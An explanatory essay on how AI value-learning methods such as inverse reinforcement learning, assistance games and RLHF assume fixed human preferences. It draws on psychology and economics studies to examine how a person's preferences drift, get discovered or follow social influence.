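# Should an AI System Act on Human Preferences That Shift with Social Influence, Habit and Expected Outcomes?

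## How AI systems learn and follow human preferences

Value learning is any method by which an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on it. For example, a video site learns from clicks, and a chatbot's developers train it on the judgements of paid annotators. Engineers use these methods because they can seldom write down in advance, completely and correctly, what would be a good outcome for someone else. The system usually learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, higher for what the person wants more.

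Most of this work simplifies by assuming that one unchanging reward function describes a person for as long as the system serves them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this the static-preference assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Experiments by psychologists and economists provide evidence against it, showing that a person's preferences change with what other people want, what the person owns or is used to, and what the person expects to get. A system that helps someone for an afternoon can ignore these changes, but an assistant that manages someone's travel and money for years will eventually have learned two opposing preferences from the same person.

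### Revealed and stated preferences

A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices or actions. Someone who walks past a working lift to take the stairs presumably prefers the stairs. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting, whether in words, through ratings or by picking the better of two options.

The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), it appealed to theorists because it let them infer people's preferences directly from their choices and express the strength of each preference as a single number, called utility. Several theorems, the most famous by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey certain axioms of consistency. Reward in machine learning is more or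 less the same quantity as utility.

Real people do not always choose the best option, so machine learning researchers usually add noise to their models of human choice. In the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person makes a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is the utility the person can expect from c. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. The model thus treats each choice as partly evidence of what the person wants and partly error. Allowing for mistakes is sensible, but it makes it easy for a system to misread a person who has changed their mind, because the new choices can look like mistakes.

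### Three ways to get a reward function from a person

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and the system learns by trial and error how to score well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from what people do. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) frames the problem as finding a reward function that explains behaviour assumed to be optimal. Infinitely many functions fit, including one that gives every outcome the same reward and so makes any behaviour optimal, so researchers need a further rule for choosing among them. Assuming that the function stays fixed over time helps keep the problem manageable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most earlier methods make this assumption, and that once rewards may vary, the ambiguity can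 recur at every time step. One remedy it proposes is to favour explanations in which the reward changes as few times as possible.

Researchers who use this method also tend to assume that a person's behaviour stays the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) instead studies demonstrators who are still learning their task. Assuming that their behaviour was fixed made the inferred preferences less accurate. Modelling them as learners was enough for good results in most cases, even when the model got the details of the learning wrong. This is encouraging, but only the demonstrators' skill changed, and changes in what they wanted would be harder to infer.

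In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together while the machine keeps learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell built the approach on three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; it is uncertain at first what those preferences are; and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the idea mathematically. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the number θ on which it depends.

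In the paper's toy example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. If the person makes two paperclips, a robot that treats this as a direct sign of preference and has no other information will make ninety more. If θ is 0.52, those ninety paperclips are worth 46.8, while the mixed batch would be worth 50. The person would do better to make one of each as a hint. In this game, teaching and asking help as well as watching, so it is a more natural model of a personal assistant than silent observation.

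Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent a person's preferences as θ, a set of "static reward parameters", so their model does not describe a person whose preferences change. The game draws θ once, at the start, and θ stays fixed as the world changes. The robot is uncertain only about which fixed θ was drawn. Russell lists the plasticity of human preferences among the important unsolved problems of the approach.

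Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from stated preferences. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of turning a raw text predictor into a usable product, but it is still the main method developers use to fit the model to human preferences.

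The middle step is where preferences become numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They then looked for the reward function R that best predicted the answers under this rule:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

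If options A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to choose either, and if A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings corresponding to a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because raters make mistakes even when the comparison is easy.

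Their database recorded the two clips and the verdict for each comparison, but not the date, and the algorithm fitted R to all the comparisons collected so far. The estimate of R could change during training as more answers came in, but the method treated R itself as fixed. Suppose one person compares the same two options many times, always choosing A in the first half of the sessions and always B in the second. Under the rule above, the best-fitting gap between R(A) and R(B) is the logarithm of the number of verdicts for A divided by the number for B, which here is log 1, or zero. The fitted model therefore describes someone indifferent between A and B, although the person was never indifferent. The result also depends on when the developers collected their data. If three quarters of the sessions had come before the change, the model would predict A three times in four for a person who now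 wants B.

Specialists know that training on human preferences assumes a single reward function. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states formally that this function sets the odds of each option being preferred in every comparison. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, among other things, the field presumes without argument that a reward function remains a suitable target when users' preferences shift. Lambert adds that an annotator's preferences can shift within one long batch of labelling, while the training treats each label as independent of the others.

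Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than what they would like for themselves, and that developers pool the judgments of many annotators. For a general chatbot, then, what training fixes in place is closer to a common standard than to any one person's taste. The assumption that preferences stay fixed matters most when a system learns from one user and then acts for that user.

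### Why economists held tastes still

Economists also use the comparison rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as a binary logit, a standard statistical model of choice between two options, so training a reward model amounts to estimating a choice model. Economists had their own reasons for keeping the preferences in such models fixed. Rational choice theory explains how someone can act well given their preferences, and it ordinarily treats those preferences as a permanent feature of the person. Dietrich and List (2010) complain in *Where do preferences come from?* that the theory offers little explanation of where preferences come from.

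The boldest defence of the practice is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977). The Latin title means "there is no disputing about tastes", which most people take to mean that tastes are personal and beyond argument. Stigler and Becker instead argued that nobody disputes tastes for the same reason nobody disputes the Rocky Mountains, which is that they "will be there next year, too". On this view, tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people.

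Stigler and Becker's thesis that tastes stay constant was a rule for doing economics more than a finding about minds. If economists may explain any change in behaviour by a change in taste, the explanation fits every case and so predicts nothing. If they have to hold tastes constant, they must look for a change in prices or incomes, which others can check. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its results.

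Stigler and Becker applied this method even to music, arguing that people who hear a lot of good music want more of it because they get better at appreciating it, not because their tastes change. In their account, people want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and acquired skill. Past listening builds the skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation. The same appreciation then takes less time, and people seek more of it. In their similar account of fashion, people want social distinction, and when others gain it by following a new style, the rest must spend more to keep up.

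The approach is ingenious but a little too flexible, because a theorist can explain nearly any change of taste as a change in skill, price or surroundings by redescribing what the person wanted all along. That may do no harm when predicting how much music people will listen to, but it is less helpful to a system that has to act for someone. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about formal models. A designer can always add the person's current state of mind to the description of the world, but this leaves open which of the person's evaluations should count.

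The assumption that preferences are fixed suited machine learning. If a person's preferences never change, every observation of that person is evidence about the same thing, so old data stay useful and more data always help. There is also a definite best action to aim for. Lambert traces the expectation of stable rewards to the setting in which engineers developed reinforcement learning, where typical tasks had fixed goals, such as winning a game or controlling a physical system with the least energy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept static preferences as a reasonable assumption where interactions are short and the wider social context matters little. Most early applications met these conditions.

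### Changes of belief and changes of taste

Even the standard theory allows people to change their minds about what to do. Dietrich and List separate "derived" preferences over actions, which may change when a person learns something new about the likely results, from "fundamental" preferences over fully described outcomes, which the theory holds fixed. A taste change is a change in fundamental preferences, that is, in how much a person values an outcome rather than in what they believe about it.

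One of their examples, slightly extended, shows the difference. A woman who loved rich food gives it up after an illness with gallstones. Her doctor may have told her that fat brings on the attacks. If only her beliefs have changed, she would enjoy a cream sauce as much as ever but avoids it because she expects it to cause her pain. She would order it tomorrow if she learned that the doctor was wrong. If her taste has changed, richness no longer matters to her and she considers only whether a dish is healthy. Learning that the doctor was wrong would make the sauce acceptable to her, but she would no longer prefer it to an equally healthy plain dish.

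A system with a fixed reward function can handle the first version because the woman's underlying wants stay the same, and the assistant can aim at what she would choose if she had the facts right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution because it fails in the second version. When tastes drift or adapt to circumstances, the later preference may be no better informed than the earlier one, and more facts will not settle which one the assistant should serve.

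### Nadia and the car lease

Nadia used to prefer cycling to work over driving. Her colleagues all drive, her employer offers her a car, and the city cancels a planned cycle path. Months later, she says she prefers driving, and she takes the car. Her AI assistant, which she has used since she was cycling, must decide whether to renew the car lease.

Nadia's stated and revealed preferences agree, so the assistant cannot settle the matter by comparing what she says with what she does. The standard methods also help little, because none of them can represent that she wanted one thing and now wants another. Using inverse reinforcement learning with one fixed reward function, the assistant could treat her recent driving as noise, or attribute it to the car and the missing path and conclude that her tastes had not changed. A reward model fitted to all her past comparisons would average her earlier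 preference for cycling with her current preference for driving. In an assistance game, the assistant would treat her driving as further evidence about the same θ it had been estimating from her cycling, so the longer she had cycled, the more driving it would take to shift the estimate.

Part of the change may be in what Nadia believes. If she gave up cycling only because she no longer expects a safe route, then she values a safe ride as much as she ever did and would cycle again if a new path opened. But she has also spent months among people who drive, grown used to a car, and perhaps accepted the loss of the path. Any of these could have changed how much she values cycling itself. Stigler and Becker would look for the explanation in prices, broadly defined. The employer's offer made driving cheaper, and the cancelled path left her without a safe route for cycling. That might predict her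 commute very well, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to handle the lease according to the preference she had when she cycled or the one she has now that she drives, and to justify that choice.

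## Checking whether a preference has really changed

Before an assistant decides whether to act on Nadia's old preference or her new one, it should check that her preference has really changed. She used to choose the bicycle and now chooses the car. Her tastes may have changed, but people choose somewhat at random, so the difference could also be noise. She may have learned something new about the roads. Or she may always have been likely to enjoy driving to work, and only found out when her employer offered her a car.

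### What to look for

Noise is the first explanation to test, because a single reversal is weak evidence of anything else. Someone who picks the bicycle 70 per cent of the time, with no change of taste, will make different choices on two independent occasions 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Noise produces reversals in both directions, and about as many after ten minutes as after three months. A long run of identical new choices is evidence against noise, since the same person would pick the car every time in only about one in 400 runs of five choices. But this assumes the choices are independent, and one puncture could explain five days of driving in the same week.

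When new information changes someone's behaviour, the change usually starts at an identifiable time and affects only the choices the information is relevant to. If Nadia stopped cycling because she learned that her route was dangerous, she would probably still hire bicycles on holiday in places with good paths, and go back to cycling if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The assistant can also ask her what she would do if the route were safe.

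People should discover whether they like an option soon after they first get real experience of it. If Nadia had hardly ever driven before and found within weeks that she liked it, she may have discovered a preference she already had. If she drove to work for ten years before she took up cycling, she had little left to learn about whether she likes driving.

The evidence that a person's tastes have changed is strong when they already knew both options well, no relevant fact has changed, and they give the same new answer when asked again later. It is stronger if the new preference also appears in other circumstances, for example if Nadia now hires a car even where cycling is safe and pleasant. This conclusion rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, so it is only as reliable as the checks for them. Several causes can also act at once.

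### Asking the same question again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to make the same moral decisions repeatedly over several days, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions; 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not remember them. Participants who finished all five sessions therefore judged each of these six pairs ten times.

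Participants gave an answer other than their most common one between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced.

To separate a change in reasoning from plain inconsistency, Keswani and colleagues added a second measure. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session, applied the models from different sessions to 10,000 random pairs, and counted how often the models agreed, after correcting for chance. Someone who wavers on hard pairs but weighs the features in the same way throughout would have unstable answers and a stable model. Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then split the participants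 at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Similar models across sessions | Different models across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people, who relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them | 49 people, who did the same but started with a more complex model |
| Unstable answers | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing the weights |

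The second measure can show a change even when a person's values have not changed. Sixty answers are not many for estimating the weights of eight features, so a person who answers carelessly can produce a different model each session. The two measures were in fact strongly correlated (0.65). Keswani and colleagues accept that the people who were unstable on both may have answered more randomly, and these people also answered faster than those whose answers alone were unstable.

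Answers were also less stable on pairs that a person's own model rated as close. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign of more than random noise. But Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of noisy choice, also predicts more reversals when two options are nearly equal, so random noise could explain the finding just as well.

Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher on average for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled answers showed a smaller gap, of 5 points, but only because it did worse for every group. In another test, the researchers trained a model on one session and used it to predict the later ones. For the people who were unstable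 on both measures, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three comparisons out of four. This is better evidence of drift than a high error rate, because constant noise makes a model inaccurate from the start but doesn't make its errors increase over time. Tiredness could still explain the rise if people answered more carelessly as the study went on.

The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they were tired of reading about all eight. A system that helps to allocate kidneys should probably learn from considered judgement, but not from choices made out of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is correct, and that they also need to collect people's reasons.

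Participants in the kidney study were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over days, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods. The study's stability score pools questions repeated within a session with questions repeated several days apart. An assistant that serves one person for years could make better use of repeated questions by comparing short gaps with long ones. If someone reverses 10 per cent of their answers within the hour and 10 per cent after a month, there is no sign of drift. If the figure after a month is 40 per cent, the difference would be hard to put down to noise. The assistant should not repeat questions too often, since making a choice can itself change what a person later prefers.

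### Discovering a taste one already had

The economist Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people may have stable tastes but learn them only through experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, built an online game to see how people choose when this is true. The 646 participants spent a small budget over 10 or 20 rounds on bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value for each participant, between 50 and 80 points. The points counted towards their pay. Participants saw only a rough guess at a fruit's value until they bought a unit of it, and then the software showed them the true value.

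Participants' tastes could not change in this game, but they still reversed earlier choices. The first five rounds gave each participant a set of choices that could later be reversed, and after that, reversals became less common as the game went on. Discovery also slowed. In the 20-round version, participants discovered roughly one new value per round in rounds 2 to 6, but only 0.08 per round in rounds 15 to 18. An observer who suspects discovery should look for early switching that declines as the person runs out of new things to try.

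Choices also settled before people knew all their tastes. Only half of those who played 20 rounds tried everything, and three quarters bought nothing new in the last five rounds. About a third had tried every fruit they expected to like more than bread but had missed at least one they would have liked more. They had little reason to try it, so they might never have found out. People bought the fruits they overestimated and were disappointed, but they often didn't try the ones they underestimated, so by the last round they undervalued the fruits they had never tried by about 15 points on average. Participants still earned about 95 per cent of the possible points in the final round, but Delaney and colleagues expect bigger losses with houses, jobs and partners, which are harder to try out.

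Years of steady choices therefore do not prove that a person knows what they like. An assistant that always orders someone's usual meal will observe stable behaviour, but may be preventing them from finding something better. If they later switch, they may be making a discovery they could have made much earlier.

The game also shows that discovery and noise can occur together. In 21 per cent of choices, participants bought an item they had already tried although they knew a better one was available. The better item was usually worth fewer than ten points more. A system that attributed every reversal to learning would have been wrong about many of these choices.

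### Preferences that people form while answering

Delaney and colleagues set the true values in advance, so their participants always had something to discover. Real people may have no definite preference to discover. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people often construct one while answering a question.

The best-known evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device could turn either answer into a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than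 95 per cent of them all valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. An irrelevant number can influence which price in that range they give first, and they then keep later answers consistent with that price. Their choices therefore look orderly even though the starting point was arbitrary.

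Direct experience did not remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people, mostly students, heard an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. They all then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing tones of various lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that people sometimes do not know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

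Later attempts to repeat the pricing result have had mixed results. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) ran new versions with 392 participants and found clear effects, near the middle of the range of earlier results. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments suggested. People's valuations are probably less arbitrary than the first results implied, but an irrelevant number can still influence them.

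An assistant can also mistake the effect of its own question for a change in the user's preferences. Suppose it asks Nadia in January whether she would pay $400 a month for a car, then asks how much a car is worth to her. In June it repeats the questions but starts from $250. If her figure drops, the lower starting price may be the cause. The assistant can check by varying that price at random, or by asking her to rank options, since the students' rankings were much more stable than their prices. If Nadia had no definite figure in mind before January, she had no earlier valuation to change.

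### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

With enough observation, a system might seem able to work out from behaviour alone what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it cannot. They describe a person using a reward function, for what the person wants, and a planner, for whatever turns those wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. Two opposite descriptions of Nadia, for example, both predict that she drives:

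- She prefers driving and always picks the option she likes best.
- She prefers cycling and always picks the option she likes least.

Further observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A programmer can turn any sensible description of Nadia into one in which she always picks what she likes least by adding two minus signs, one in front of her wants and one in front of the planner. This hardly makes the description longer, so it can't be rejected as needlessly complicated. Some useless descriptions are shorter still, such as that Nadia wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human wants and biases would be longer than these, so favouring the simplest explanation can lead a system away from the truth.

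The problem also arises with ordinary motives. In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and matches Bob's confident bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. Nadia's switch is ambiguous in the same way. She may have come to like cars, or she may like cycling as much as before but have an exaggerated fear of traffic.

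*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) treats preferences as mental states that cause choices. This view seems right for an assistant that is supposed to serve the person behind the behaviour. It implies that there is a fact about whether Nadia's taste changed, even if we can't tell from her commuting. Some economists would deny that there is a problem, because they use "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, so a new pattern of choice is a new preference. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a preference could then never explain a choice, because it would only describe the choice again.

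People judge one another's wishes, and often agree, so they must be relying on beliefs that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A designer might assume, for example, that people choose better when they are rested and informed, or that tastes usually change more slowly than moods. These assumptions are reasonable, but the designer should state them, because someone with different ones could conclude from the same record that Nadia changed her mind in March, in June or not at all.

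### When clicks and words disagree

Asking people what they want provides evidence that their behaviour doesn't, but their answers can conflict with their behaviour even at a single moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this conflict on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways, and so treated engagement as a revealed preference. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

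Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The political tweets it selected were also considerably angrier. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets. Someone who compared a user's clicks this month with the same user's survey answers last month could therefore see a change in preference where there was none. To detect a real change, a system has to compare clicks with earlier clicks and survey answers with earlier survey answers.

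People's considered answers to a survey may also favour their own group. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards their own. The share of tweets hostile to the other side stayed roughly the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, half of them the algorithm's choices, so a larger pool might give a better result.

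Neither kind of evidence should be the default. Clicks can reflect impulse and habit, and they depend on which options were available. Answers to hypothetical questions have no consequences for the person giving them, and the price people say they would pay can differ from what they really pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, calls this gap hypothetical bias. People can also misdescribe how they choose. In the kidney study, the participants with the most stable answers said they cared about more features than their choices reflected. Welfare economists have traditionally deferred to choice, but that is a view about whose judgement should count, not evidence that choices show more accurately what people want.

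A system therefore has to check for anything that could have distorted each piece of evidence. People may spend time on an infuriating tweet without wanting more of them, or casually mention buying an electric car and never do it. Evidence is stronger when people's words and actions agree, unless the same error affects both. Nadia says she prefers driving and does drive, but an exaggerated fear of traffic could explain both.

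## Preferences that follow what other people want

Nadia's colleagues all drive to work, and their example could have led her to drive too in several ways. She may have concluded that the road is probably dangerous, since nobody else cycles. She may want their approval, and drive to avoid jokes about her helmet. Or, after months of hearing people talk fondly about their cars, she may have come to value driving more for itself. Only the last is a change in taste. The first is a new belief, and the second is a response to social pressure.

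Psychologists draw a related distinction between public compliance (going along with a group while privately disagreeing) and private acceptance (adopting the group's view as one's own). *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (2022) traces this distinction to the psychologist Herbert Kelman. The distinction separates conforming for approval from other kinds of social influence, but it does not separate learning new information from acquiring a new taste. For example, if Nadia privately accepts that the road is dangerous, she has changed a belief rather than a taste.

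### Agreeing in public and in private

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The six to eight other people in the room worked for Asch, and on some trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant spoke. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that the 123 participants gave that wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of those trials. In one of Asch's comparisons, people conformed on 43 per cent of such trials when they answered publicly and 12.5 per cent when they answered privately, while people under no group pressure made errors 1 per cent of the time. Most of the effect therefore looks like people going along with an answer they didn't believe, though some seem to have accepted it.

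Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the results from 202. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The researchers also asked five yes-or-no political questions, and varied the group's answers between sessions. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said so too, but only 29 per cent did when the group said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Political opinions are closer to preferences than judgements about lines are, but participants answered aloud among strangers, so the gap does not show that anyone's opinions changed.

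A private answer is better evidence than a public one, but people may still want to please an audience they only imagine. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, cite an analysis of nearly 100 studies that found no difference between public and anonymous conformity. But comparing different groups of people can hide a real difference. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, tested the same 21 women both ways, asking them to place shades of grey on a scale from 0 to 100. Three confederates gave answers that were off by about 15 points. The women's answers moved towards the confederates' by about 1.5 points when they typed them privately and 4.3 when they said them aloud. The sample was small, but the result suggests that privacy removes a good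 part of the pressure.

### Songs and votes

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn what others want from sales, queues and ratings. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some participants chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. A song could therefore become a hit in one world and fail in another.

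Showing the counts made success more unequal and harder to predict. The songs that people liked most when choosing alone rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely became hits, but the success of the others varied widely. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

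These experiments show that other people's choices affect what a person chooses, but they are weaker evidence that those choices affect what the person likes. A download count can change which songs someone tries without changing how much they enjoy any of them. As in the game with fictional fruits, people who cannot try everything may never find the option they would like most. Two worlds of listeners with identical tastes could end up with different hits because they listened to different songs first.

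Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly manipulated the starting ratings of comments on a news-sharing site over five months. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A positive starting rating made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent on average. Readers tended to correct a negative starting rating. Some of the effect came from more people voting, and some from people judging the comments differently. But people who judged a comment differently did not necessarily change what they wanted to read.

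### What brain scans add

Because people can conform even in private, some researchers have looked for a change in how the brain values things. In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces and then showed them a supposed group average. When the group disagreed, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, a region that helps to process conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting rewards. This pattern resembled a prediction error, the signal that an outcome differed from what the brain expected. The stronger it was, the more people later moved towards the group's rating. The brain may therefore treat disagreement as a mistake to correct, but this does not show that people afterwards found the faces more or less attractive.

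Zaki and colleagues had fourteen young men rate 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale and showed them invented peer ratings for about 120 of the faces. Half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a brain scanner, without the peer ratings on the screen. Among faces they had originally rated about equally, ratings rose by 0.10 points on average if the supposed peers had rated the face higher, and fell by 0.33 if the peers had rated it lower. The nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, both linked to value, also responded more strongly to the faces that peers had rated higher. Both regions responded when the men won money. Zaki and colleagues argue that a wish to fit in could change what someone reports, but that there is no obvious way it could change these brain responses.

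This is evidence for private acceptance, but the sample was small and the measure indirect. The nucleus accumbens also responds to agreeing with others, so its activity might reflect a remembered social signal as well as the attractiveness of the face. Zaki and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which adolescents changed their ratings of songs to match the songs' popularity, but activity in the brain's value regions showed no matching change. That study instead found activity in regions its researchers linked to anxiety about rejection. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* (2019) only partly reproduced the pattern from the 2009 experiment, finding no extra response to disagreement in the rostral cingulate zone.

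In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) tested whether people find agreement rewarding. Across two studies, 359 people gambled in groups of three. After each choice, they saw what the others had chosen and what both options had paid, against a background colour that depended on the result. Participants came to find the colours that appeared with winnings more pleasant, but not those that appeared with agreement. If agreeing were rewarding in the same way as money, both should have become more pleasant. A model in which people copied one another also explained their choices better than one in which they enjoyed agreeing. People may therefore conform without valuing the option more or getting any pleasure from fitting in, at least when choosing between abstract shapes.

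### Learning from others what to want

In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) studied patience, a preference that researchers can measure with real money. They asked 738 people aged 14 to 24 to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. In a common model, a reward R after a delay D is worth R / (1 + K × D) now, where a higher K means less patience. If K is 0.01 per day, £20 in a hundred days is worth £10 today.

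After the first round, participants learned to predict the choices of a peer, whom the researchers had simulated with a different K. They then chose for themselves again. The researchers paid out one of each participant's own choices and told them there were no right answers. The sums and dates were on the screen, so the peer's choices gave no new information about the offers, and participants earned nothing extra by agreeing with the peer. Even so, the vast majority moved towards the peer's level of patience without going beyond it.

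The researchers explain this by supposing that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat the tastes of similar people as evidence. In a simplified version, where the person knows the peer's taste exactly, the new estimate is a weighted average:

new k = (k_self / u² + k_peer / 2σ²) / (1 / u² + 1 / 2σ²)

Here k is the logarithm of K, u is how unsure the person is of their own taste, and σ is how much they expect similar people to differ from a shared average. If σ is 1, the person moves a third of the way towards the peer when u is 1, and two thirds of the way when u is 2.

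As the model predicts, people with more variable choices moved further. But the researchers estimated u and σ partly from the same choices that showed the move, so some of that match was built in. Participants also became slightly more patient overall, which the model did not explain. *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence* (2022) describes similar "contagion" in choices about gambles and moral questions, so the effect is probably not limited to patience.

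Whether this is a change in taste depends on what the person was unsure about. Moutoussis and colleagues define taste strictly, as the value someone gives directly to the features of an outcome. Switching from oranges to apples because oranges do not sell would not count as a change in taste. By this definition, participants who changed their K changed their taste. But in their model, each participant also has a true K and is trying to discover it. If so, the peer may have helped them find a taste they already had, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which description is right.

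### How long the influence lasts

If people have learned something true about themselves from a group, they have little reason to return to their old preferences once the group is gone. Huang, Kendrick and Yu (2014), in *Conformity to the opinions of other people lasts for no more than 3 days*, asked Chinese students to rate 280 faces and, after each rating, showed them a supposed average from 200 other students. When students rated the faces again one or three days later, their ratings had moved towards the group's. Students who returned after a week or three months showed no such effect.

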